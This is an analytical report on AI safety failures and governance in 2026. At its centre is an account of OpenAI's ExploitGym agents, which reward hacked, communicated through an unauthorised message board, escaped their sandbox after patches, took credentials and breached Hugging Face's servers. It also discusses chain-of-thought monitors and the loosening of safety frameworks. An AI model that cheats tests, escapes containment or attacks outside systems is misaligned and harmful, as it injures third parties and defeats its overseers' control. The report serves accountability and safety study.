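Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning, but it identified a decision that probably made Mythos 5 worse. It had trained two versions, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without them. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic chose that version because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy. It now calls this choice a mistake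 and says it won't accept such a compromise in more powerful models.

The evidence at the time raised only a vague doubt, and a reasonable developer might have made the same choice for an ordinary chatbot. But Mythos 5 was exceptionally good at hacking, and Anthropic planned to release it with fewer safeguards, so the possible harm was much larger. That would have justified keeping the exercises, or at least testing further, even if it made the model somewhat less usable.

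## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face breach: warnings before the harm

OpenAI's staff noticed trouble much sooner than Anthropic, which took about seven months to notice the earliest of its models' break-ins. On three occasions between late May and early July 2026, OpenAI's staff found AI agents breaking the rules of their test environment, and each time the tests carried on or soon restarted. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets and has more than 18 million developers as users.

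OpenAI was running these agents internally, not releasing them to the public. About 95% of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to sell, according to *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026). The rest ran on a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. The case belongs here because OpenAI had evidence of a fault and had to choose whether to continue, the same kind of decision a company can face with a finished product.

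Outsiders have even less chance to question a model's internal use than its release, because an unreleased model has no customers to complain about it and nobody expects it to have a system card. According to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, US federal rules don't require developers to report on internal models or incidents involving them. OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily on 21 July.

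### From the first sighting to the shutdown

OpenAI was running several experiments, including ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. For ExploitGym, it switched off the filters that protect its commercial models, because a filtered model would look less dangerous than it is. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it makes isolation and monitoring much more important. Most agents were supposed to work alone in sandboxes, many of them without internet access. But some left messages for one another in an internal service meant for downloading software, and some reached the internet.

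OpenAI gave the dates in a technical report on 26 August:

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent using the improvised message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Did not stop the work |
| 27 June | An alert about agents scanning the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | Advised that the run did not need to stop |
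| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator-level control of the download service, which had crashed | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 19–20 July | Agents inside OpenAI's own systems, and then a link to the attack on Hugging Face | Stopped ExploitGym and told Hugging Face |
| 23–29 July | One more copy of the research model still running | Shut down the model family, with the last copy stopped on 29 July |

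The breach happened between the restart and the alert of 19 July. Agents had internet access again by early 8 July. On 10 July they obtained working login details for Hugging Face accounts. From 11 to 13 July they ran their own commands on 41 of the company's production servers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It went to the police before it knew who was responsible and announced the breach on 16 July, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe.

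OpenAI made the connection only after its agents had also got into OpenAI's own systems. Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* that the agents could read 956 secrets stored there, including credentials from OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

*Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) correctly counts 64 days from the first sighting to the shutdown of the last copy, but the last 16 came after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The intervals before 11 July are more useful for judging whether OpenAI could have prevented the breach. By that date, 46 days had passed since the first sighting, 14 since the June alert and 4 since the restart.

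### How much each decision mattered

The restart on 7 July is the hardest decision to defend. OpenAI had blocked the weakness its staff found and reported it to the software's maker, much as a company would after an ordinary break-in. But the intruders were OpenAI's own agents, and it put the same kind of agents back on the same tests, where they had the same reason to look for another way out. They found one within about a day.

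The advice of 27 June is easier to understand, because the on-call staff had traced the scanning to a hacking test, and agents in such a test are supposed to probe things. Stopping that run probably would not have prevented the breach by itself, since the attack came from tests that started later. But the agents had gained administrator-level control the day before the alert, and if the staff had kept looking, they might have discovered this eight days earlier than OpenAI did.

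The largest effect may have come from OpenAI's inaction in May, when no one had yet been hurt. OpenAI was then training the research model that later led the attack. OpenAI says the agents that rebuilt the message board in July had been trained while the earlier board and the unintended internet access were available. If OpenAI had closed both in May, the model would have had less opportunity to learn these habits, though it is unknown how much difference that would have made.

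### The employees' emails

Months before the breach, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so OpenAI could release the models on time. The exchange became public on 29 September in The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a passage in which the employees say that OpenAI added no security measures afterwards.

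The employees seem to have identified the right precaution. OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning and flag misbehaviour. It used them on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, when it knew what to look for. Still, extending an existing monitor to more tests would have taken computing power and staff time, but not a research breakthrough.

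The release schedule explains only part of what happened. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model that led the attack, so no launch date depended directly on it. But OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the same environment, and a decision to leave such tests unmonitored to save time would have affected both models.

*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times article, reports that OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company takes every safety report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. He also acknowledged that OpenAI needs to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development. These remarks don't explain why the executives answered as they did. Employees told the Times that the president, Greg Brockman, and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made most everyday security decisions, and that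 Sam Altman was not closely involved.

Some other employees had raised security concerns even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The article followed OpenAI's discovery of a recording device in an executive conference room. These older complaints are weak evidence about the breach, because protecting a building from spies is a different problem from containing agents in a sandbox.

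Joshua Saxe, a security executive quoted by the Times, thought OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a laboratory that had grown very fast and cared more about beating its rivals. There is some support for this explanation, since Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed that their models had attacked real systems during tests. But Anthropic discovered its cases only afterwards, whereas OpenAI's staff saw part of theirs as it happened. Competition can explain why a company tests quickly, but it is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI restarted a test two days after finding that agents had taken over part of its own infrastructure.

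Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, expects the emails to be the main exhibit if anyone sues OpenAI over its agents. He compares them to the scandal over the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank had proved vulnerable in Ford's own crash tests. The comparison fits what OpenAI knew, because its executives had been warned about a missing precaution they could have added, as Tesla had in *Benavides*. But the warning was that monitoring was poor, which is less specific than a warning that these agents were getting out, and the breach did not injure anyone. Several state and federal authorities are investigating.

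### Three dismissals and two accounts of them

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the investigation of the breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI had brought in, and for Redwood Research, another safety organisation. News reports do not identify any of the three as the employees who had emailed executives.

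In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, posted on X, the researchers said the firings were discouraging colleagues from speaking freely and urged the company to keep its promise to let outside evaluators in. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni said he had heard that he talked too much to outside safety groups, and denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She wrote that she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove her access. Balesni and Korbak said in their first interview, *Fired OpenAI researchers say independent safety audits aren't going well* (Roose and Newton, 2026), that they had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's short-term interests.

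OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It told NPR that each had violated policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (NPR, 2026) reported that a research leader wrote in an internal memo that the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations. METR declined to comment on the firings.

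The two accounts could both be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforces strictly only against people who annoy it. Comparing their treatment with that of other employees who mishandled information could show whether this happened, but outsiders can't see those records.

The dismissals happened almost three months after the breach, so they aren't evidence of what OpenAI knew before it, though Nguyen and colleagues call them "telling". Their effect on future warnings matters more. If employees believe that the company fired their colleagues for talking to evaluators, some will keep quiet about the next message board. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is entirely accurate, because the company has not published details that would reassure them.

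### OpenAI's explanation: misaligned strategies

OpenAI describes the agents' behaviour as misaligned and identifies four patterns behind it. The main one is reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score in a way the test's designers did not intend. The agents were looking for ExploitGym's answers instead of doing the exercises. They also kept trying when a task looked impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another.

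Difficult tasks made this much worse. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Per task, an unsolved one was therefore

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that a model had solved. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible. OpenAI now says it is expanding training that rewards models for stopping safely, similar to the exercises that Anthropic regretted leaving out for Mythos 5.

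Training had partly taught the models to behave this way by rewarding behaviour that nobody at OpenAI wanted. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI later found that complex cheating of this kind had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model, as had the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents.

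The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them already had the answer they needed through cheating. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents got their answers, but some had read about ExploitGym online and concluded that it would, so they kept searching for material that would make the cheating look legitimate.

The agents' behaviour is good evidence of an alignment failure. They pursued a goal OpenAI had not given them, using methods it had not allowed, and some noted in their reasoning that the attack was probably unauthorised. But OpenAI mostly explained what happened inside the models. It said much less about why people who had seen the warning signs let the tests continue.

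### Nguyen and colleagues' explanation: AI model hazards

Nguyen and colleagues object to calling the agents "rogue" or "misaligned". In their view, a model has no intentions of its own, and its outputs result from human decisions about goals, permissions and safeguards. They propose the term "AI model hazards" for what went wrong, meaning conventional failures of technical and operational safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. Investigators should therefore start with who decided what, and when. Starting with why the model misbehaved could help the company defend itself, by making the breach look like a strange new event that nobody could have foreseen.

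They link their argument to a 2024 claim by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI safety is not a property of a model. A model asked for a persuasive email, for instance, has no information about whether a marketer or a fraudster will send it. A model's safety depends on who uses it, what it is connected to and what other protections exist, so testing the model alone can't establish it.

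OpenAI's own results support Narayanan and Kapoor. After the breach, the company measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. When OpenAI gave the same model the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. These were early experiments, and OpenAI had an interest in showing that its commercial products are safer than the models in its internal tests. But if changing the setup can reduce the danger this much, OpenAI can hardly blame the model alone.

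OpenAI also lacked ordinary precautions for handling a hazard. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former contractor at OpenAI, told Booth that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure". This one was connected to a download service, so it was not fully sealed. Khlaaf used to audit safety systems at nuclear plants, which often physically disconnect those systems from the internet. Engineers could do the same for a hacking test without a theory of how models think, though they would have the inconvenience of copying in the necessary software beforehand.

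Nguyen and colleagues go too far in treating the model's character as irrelevant. Agents in the same environment, with access to the same message board, behaved differently. One read about the attack on Hugging Face's servers, called it "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and declined to take part. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack, but the other 500 can't all be counted as refusals because many may have had no occasion to join. Still, if OpenAI had trained the model so that nearly all agents refused, the same poor supervision would have led to far less damage.

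### Whether the explanations conflict

OpenAI mostly explains why the agents attacked Hugging Face, while Nguyen and colleagues mostly explain why nobody stopped them. Either better training or a responder who kept the tests switched off on 7 July could have been enough to prevent the breach. According to 杨's summary of the Times article, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research group, criticised both the company's poor security controls and a careless training process that left its models inclined to do dangerous things.

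The causes also affected each other. The late May sighting was a supervision problem, but OpenAI was still training the research model, so leaving the problem alone may have made the model worse. That makes it difficult to separate the misalignment entirely from the management failure.

OpenAI calls the breach an outlier that resulted from a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", while Nguyen and colleagues say the escape was foreseeable. The dates mostly support Nguyen and colleagues. By 7 July, OpenAI had evidence that its agents had communicated without permission, reached the internet and taken control of internal systems. It could have predicted that they would try again, even though the particular software flaws they exploited in July were new and nobody could have listed them in advance.

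Nguyen and colleagues also write that there is no evidence that the agents could not be controlled. This is true in the sense that OpenAI could switch them off, as it did in late July, but it is doubtful that OpenAI could contain them while they were running, because they got out again about a day after it repaired the environment. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that it was impossible to patch everything "that a creative AI can do". If that is right, alignment research is needed alongside ordinary security, and a company without reliable containment has more reason to stop a test early.

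The outside investigation did little to explain management's decisions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research. They studied what the agents did and why, not how well the safeguards worked or how OpenAI responded. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to analyse it.

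OpenAI also limited the dates, asking the investigators to cover 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Jackson and Ford put the start at 26 June. Both periods exclude the late May sighting. The narrow scope may have had practical reasons, given how short the visit was. But the public now has independent evidence about the agents while relying mainly on OpenAI's own account of its managers, which is the imbalance that Nguyen and colleagues warn about.

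### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan offers an explanation for why sensible people ignore warnings. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas burned through a rubber seal in a booster rocket. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, although the design did not allow for any damage. Because the shuttles kept returning safely, engineers and managers gradually came to regard some damage as acceptable. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of warning signs the normalisation of deviance, and it can happen without anyone knowingly breaking a rule.

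OpenAI's dates only partly fit this pattern. Staff saw forbidden behaviour in May, no serious harm followed, and in June other staff saw more of it and judged that the run could continue. But normalisation requires people to learn from the earlier harmless episodes, and there is no public evidence that the on-call staff in June knew what the other team had seen in May. Six weeks is also much shorter than the years over which NASA grew used to damaged seals.

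The response of 5 July fits even less well. Staff opened a security incident, took the service offline and spent two days on repairs, which is not how people treat something they consider normal. OpenAI says the leaders responsible did not know about the message board or did not understand its significance. That lack of information is closer to another of Vaughan's ideas, "structural secrecy", in which the way an organisation divides its work hides the seriousness of a problem from the people making decisions. The May team, the June responders and the July leaders may each have had a piece of evidence that looked minor by itself.

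The evidence of normalisation is better over a longer period. Booth's anonymous source said that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside OpenAI, and that models had broken out of sandboxes before. OpenAI usually responded by patching the hole, as it did on 5 and 6 July. If earlier escapes had all ended harmlessly after a patch, staff would have had good reason to expect the same again. However, this is one person's account, and OpenAI did not tolerate every escape. The day before it disclosed the breach, it revealed that it had shut down another internal model for getting out of its sandbox.

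The executives' reply to the emails also resembles what Vaughan found at NASA, where people took the pressure of the launch schedule for granted. An executive who has heard many warnings and seen most releases go well may sincerely believe that this one will too. That would make the reply less sinister, but it might still not have been careful enough.

### The risk of hindsight

The on-call staff didn't know that a breach would follow, as readers of the table of dates do. They may have handled many alerts that came to nothing, which a timeline of the disaster would leave out. Under 27 June, Nguyen and colleagues' timeline mentions about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. But in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), one of the investigators dates the 1,200 agents to 7–13 July, after the restart. The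 responders in June may have been looking at something much smaller.

However, pausing a test can be justified even if most alerts are harmless. To use invented numbers, suppose staff receive 200 similar alerts a year, one of which would lead to a breach costing $30 million, and pausing a test until someone understands the alert costs $50,000. Pausing every time would cost $10 million a year and save $30 million, even though 199 of the 200 pauses would achieve nothing. If each pause cost $200,000, the policy would cost $40 million a year, which is more than it would save.

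The disruption from a pause therefore matters more than whether staff could have recognised this alert as the dangerous one. On 5 July, OpenAI had already stopped the tests, so it only had to leave them off for longer. That would have delayed some research and perhaps a release. After the breach, the company halted much more of its work, including its largest planned training run, and delayed its next model, Astra.

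OpenAI writes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response. In the blog post published the same day, it writes that they "should" have, a wording that would be much more useful to a plaintiff alleging negligence.

On 27 June, the test kept running because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. When its monitors send an alert of the highest severity, the company now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule would have applied to the test only if the monitors had given the alert that rating.

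## Safety policies that change when competitors move ahead

OpenAI compressed GPT-4o's testing in 2024 to meet a launch date, and in 2026 its executives told worried employees that testing had to keep pace with releases. Developers write safety frameworks partly to resist such pressure, by setting rules before launch week. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules now let each company go ahead with fewer precautions than it thinks ideal if a rival is careless.

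### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three dangerous abilities: making biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research itself. OpenAI undertakes not to release a model that reaches its "High" threshold in any of these until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It then reserves the right to require less. If another developer builds or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this, it may lower its own requirements in that area, but only if it

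- judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and shares information to show it.

Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause within a day. OpenAI says it would keep its safeguards stronger than the careless rival's "to avoid a race to the bottom on safety", which would partly work. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, and two careful companies scored 90 and 85. If both had OpenAI's clause, neither could use the other's score to justify falling below it. But if a third company scored 40, both could fall to 41. The least careful developer would then set the standard for everyone, unless the other two concluded that this would meaningfully increase the overall risk. Each would make that judgement itself, and the worse its rivals are, the easier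 it is to decide that one more weak model makes little difference.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, but it has to announce a lowering of standards only when it formally adjusts its requirements. A rival's carelessness could therefore influence an ordinary decision without requiring such an announcement.

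OpenAI has since published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and European rules, and wrote then that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind wrote in the February 2025 version of its own framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, but it set no conditions like OpenAI's.

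### Anthropic's old and new rules

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The version in force when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 was more detailed. If a model needed Level 3 safeguards that the company could not provide immediately, it would find interim measures that gave the same assurance. If it couldn't, it would withdraw the model, or delete the model's parameters if the problem was the risk of theft. It would also stop training any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

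Anthropic qualified this promise in a footnote, saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it lowered the safeguards, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* shows that the October 2024 version already contained the footnote. So at least since then, Anthropic had not promised to stop regardless of what its rivals did, though it was easy to read the policy that way.

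On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, which means one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year.

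| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A careless competitor is level or ahead | No promise to delay |

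Delaying puts Anthropic at relatively little disadvantage in the first two situations, because either nobody is close enough to overtake it or the same precautions are slowing everyone down. The third situation is the one people worry about, and there Anthropic promises to explain its decision. If it thinks the industry's overall risk is high and goes ahead partly because others are creating that risk anyway, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body it consults on policy changes, must both approve.

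Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not promise to stay safer than a careless competitor that moves ahead, but it plans to keep at least its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, whatever others do. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit (Anthropic policy page, 2026). Any company is free to do this, and the clarification does not commit Anthropic to anything. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still includes the appendix on competitors.

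### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement of the February change, Anthropic (2026) says its thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer show that the risk is low. But passing them doesn't show that the risk is high, and by the time a long laboratory trial produces results, more powerful models are already available. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. Such unclear evidence was unlikely to persuade them, and American politics had meanwhile shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

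Anthropic also says some of the safeguards it had planned for more dangerous models might be impossible for one company to provide alone. The research organisation RAND describes the strongest of its security standards, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". A company that had promised to meet such a standard or stop would have had to stop indefinitely or redefine the standard until it was easy to meet. Anthropic says it considered making the higher levels easy to comply with, but rejected this as contrary to the policy's spirit.

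That is a good reason to drop an impossible promise, but a weaker reason to completely drop the promise to pause. Anthropic said that Level 3 safeguards had been affordable. It gave up the commitment to pause in case careful developers stopped while careless ones carried on, a situation it said had "not yet arisen". An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

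One reason to change a rule early is that a company will find it much harder to judge the rule fairly once a launch is at stake. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi argues that companies should need far better reasons to loosen their rules when an event is pending. His main complaint about the February policy is that Anthropic now has to convince only itself. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he writes that the company promises a good argument for safety, but "They decide what is a good argument." According to thezvi, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change inside Anthropic, maintains that the specific commitments were a mistake from the start.

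Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute was more critical, calling the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". She also thinks Anthropic has always paid too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to the harm its chatbots can do now. Her complaint also applies to OpenAI, since neither company's framework would have stopped a release over sycophancy or hallucination, even if every competitor had been cautious.

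### The argument against stopping alone

Anthropic's best defence is that if a careful company stops alone, the risk remains and the company loses its influence. Anthropic says the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and it could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

A hypothetical example shows when this would be right. Suppose careless developers create a 9.5% chance of a catastrophe and the careful one adds 0.5 points, for a total of 10%. If the careful developer stops, the chance falls to 9.5%. If it continues, and its research and lobbying make its rivals safer by one point, the chance falls to 9%, so it should continue. But this conclusion depends on the one-point reduction, which nobody has measured, and the people estimating it have a large financial stake in the result.

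Every developer can also make the same argument. If five companies each contribute 2 points to a 10% risk, each can truthfully say that stopping alone would leave the risk at 8%, so all five continue and it stays at 10%. Anthropic accepts that the problem is collective, and writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to decide which developers must prove their systems safe and whether the proof is adequate. A developer that sincerely believes this should lobby hard for binding rules, even expensive ones. Outsiders can check its lobbying much more easily than its estimate of its own influence.

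The argument for relaxing safety policies when competitors move ahead is stronger for some harms than for others. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon will look for whichever capable model has the weakest safeguards, so one developer's caution may achieve little. But a person who uses ChatGPT for company does not look for the most sycophantic model, so if OpenAI had delayed its April 2025 update, the harm would not have moved to a rival.

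### The Center for AI Safety's statement

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, in a sale that raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The day before, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which says that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.

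The signatories included Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, psychologist Steven Pinker, and both safety advocates and people who want AI built as fast as possible. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CAIS bases its case on Anthropic's dropped commitments to pause, its lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, and its pitch to investors, which CAIS says presents self-improving AI as a core advantage.

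CAIS is right that Anthropic weakened its commitments, but it is less fair to say the company did so "quietly", since it published the new policy with a long explanation of what it was giving up. The organisers acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are in the same race, but they single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe one. That is a complaint about its honesty and does not show that its models are more dangerous than anyone else's. Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS, has advised Anthropic's competitor xAI, which one of the signatories co-founded. The charge about lobbying would be the most damaging if true, because the argument for staying in the race depends on the company using its influence to get better rules.

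Anthropic had answered similar criticism in September, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused it of gambling with people's lives. It said then that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It also said its Responsible Scaling Policy set out when to slow development. Since February, the policy has done so only for the two situations in which slowing down would disadvantage Anthropic least.

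### A game between two developers

A simple game shows how two developers can end up releasing flawed models when both would rather wait. Each has a model with the same known flaw and can either delay to repair it or release it now. If both delay, each earns 8. If both release, each earns 6. If only one releases, it earns 10 and the other earns 3. The table gives one developer's earnings:

| Its choice | Rival delays | Rival releases |
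|---|---|---|
| Delay | 8 | 3 |
| Release | 10 | 6 |
| Release, with an expected liability of 4 | 6 | 2 |

Without liability, a developer earns more by releasing its model, whatever its rival does. It earns 10 instead of 8 if the rival holds back, and 6 instead of 3 if the rival releases. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both release and earn 6, although both would have preferred to hold back and earn 8. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither developer is reckless or badly informed, so replacing the executives would not help.

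An expected liability of 4 for releasing, such as a 10% chance of paying 40, makes delaying the better choice. A company that delays now earns 8 instead of 6 if its rival delays, and 3 instead of 2 if its rival releases. Both companies therefore delay, pay no liability, and earn 8 each, compared with 6 each when both release without liability.

A smaller liability might not be enough. With a liability of 2.5, a developer would delay if it expected its rival to delay (earning 8 rather than 7.5), but release if it expected its rival to release (earning 3.5 rather than 3). Delay is the better choice in both cases only if the liability is above 3. The liability also has to apply to both companies. If a court can collect from an American developer but not from a foreign one, the American developer delays and earns 3 while its rival releases and earns 10.

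The game leaves out the people the flaw would hurt. Two companies could both profit from agreeing to delay and still release a dangerous product afterward, or delay a useful one for no good reason. Such an agreement between competitors might also break competition law.

It also treats the release as a single event, when real developers release several models a year and can respond to each other. Suppose each delays for as long as the other does, and releases every time once the other has broken ranks. Let d be how much a developer values the next round's earnings compared with this round's. Delaying is at least as good as breaking ranks if

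8 / (1 − d) ≥ 10 + 6d / (1 − d)

which simplifies to d ≥ 0.5. Two developers that value the next round at least half as much as this one could therefore keep delaying without any law, as long as each can see what the other is doing. That is hard when the model is in internal use. It is also hard if they believe that the next model could win the whole contest, because later rounds would then hardly matter.

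### Racing to the precipice

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman studied a contest of that kind in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI, and precautions slow a team down. The winner's level of safety, s, runs from 0 to 1 and is the chance of avoiding a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e is the teams' enmity, or how much they mind losing to each other. If there are two teams and each knows how capable the other is, the leader will choose

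s = lead / e

up to a maximum of 1. If it took any more care than this, the other team would find it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the chance rises to 80%. But if the lead stays at 0.2 and enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can afford to be completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams can increase the danger. More information can too, because teams that know a race is close have more reason to cut corners than teams that can only guess. This raises a concern about safety frameworks that have developers study their rivals' capabilities before deciding what precautions to take, although sharing evidence about safeguards might reduce the danger.

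The model overstates the danger of the race in some ways and understates it in others. It assumes that only the first to finish matters, but chatbot companies have shared a market for years. It also assumes that a disaster hurts the teams as much as anyone, but Grok's edited photos mainly hurt the people in them, so xAI had less reason to be careful than Armstrong's teams do. Neither the model nor the simpler game includes customers who pay more for a safer product or employees who resign over a dangerous one. Nobody has measured whether the real earnings resemble 10, 8, 6 and 3.

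Laboratory experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas give some reason for optimism. In a review of these experiments, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018), the economists Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette found that people cooperated more when the game was more likely to continue, but often failed to cooperate even when cooperation was possible in theory. The players are typically students playing for small sums, so the results are at best a rough guide to how companies behave with billions of dollars at stake.

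In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks. Competitive dynamics tied for the highest average severity. The experts put the chance that it would lead to a catastrophe within five years, meaning something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, at 16.6%. They thought practical precautions would bring this below about 10%, but did not think the same of the risks from dangerous capabilities or the centralisation of power. These are opinions, but they suggest that people who worry about the race do not generally consider it unstoppable.

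### Two developers that held back

In 2026, two of the leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, each held back a model that it could have sold, so competition does leave developers some choice.

Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview in April but did not release it to the public, partly because it was so good at hacking. It gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme to help them secure their software. About two months later, it publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with more safeguards. No rule had required Anthropic to wait. Its February policy set thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research, but not for hacking.

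Anthropic could probably restrict the model without much harm to itself because it was ahead. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in June that the model's ability to exploit software flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend, which does not mean it was seven months ahead of every rival. Anthropic also kept some of the benefits of having built the model by giving it to partners. The restriction doesn't seem to have reduced the company's influence, since investors valued it at $1.5 trillion that November.

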